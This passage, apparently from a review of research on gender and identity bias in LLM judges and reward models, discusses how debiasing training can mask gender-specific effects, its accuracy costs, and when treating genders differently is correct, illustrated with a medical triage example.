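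This matters for gender because the gender test puts the cue in the better answer. A judge that had learned to mark down answers with identity statements would do worse on this test, and an average over many biases could hide the decline. Zhou and colleagues give no separate result for gender after training, so they have not shown that their method reduces gender bias. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random openings to both good and bad answers.

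The new training also made the Qwen judge that writes verdicts less accurate on four general tests of judging, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The Qwen reward model gained slightly on three of the tests and lost 2.6 points on the fourth. Using more of the misleading examples made the written verdicts less accurate on most of the general tests without reducing bias further.

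### When ignoring gender is an error

All these corrections assume that gender should not affect the result, but sometimes it should. Demir and colleagues had an LLM sort 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, using a policy they had developed with experts. The LLM judged that both versions should get the same answer in 67% of the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and different answers in 15%, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 18%, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it judged either approach reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that some of these judgements are open to dispute.

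With these labels, a developer can apply the penalty only where the answers should match. When Demir and colleagues did this on a mixed set of prompts, the model's answers stayed good where gender or race was relevant, but ordinary training made those answers worse.

Averaging and removing cues make no such distinction unless the user decides when to apply them. Suppose a triage model gives a woman with lower abdominal pain an 80% probability of needing urgent care, partly because she could have an ectopic pregnancy, and gives a man with the same symptoms 30%. Averaging would give both 55%, which is too low for her and too high for him. Removing her sex from the record would hide the reason for the difference. A hospital would need clinicians to decide which complaints to exempt from the correction.
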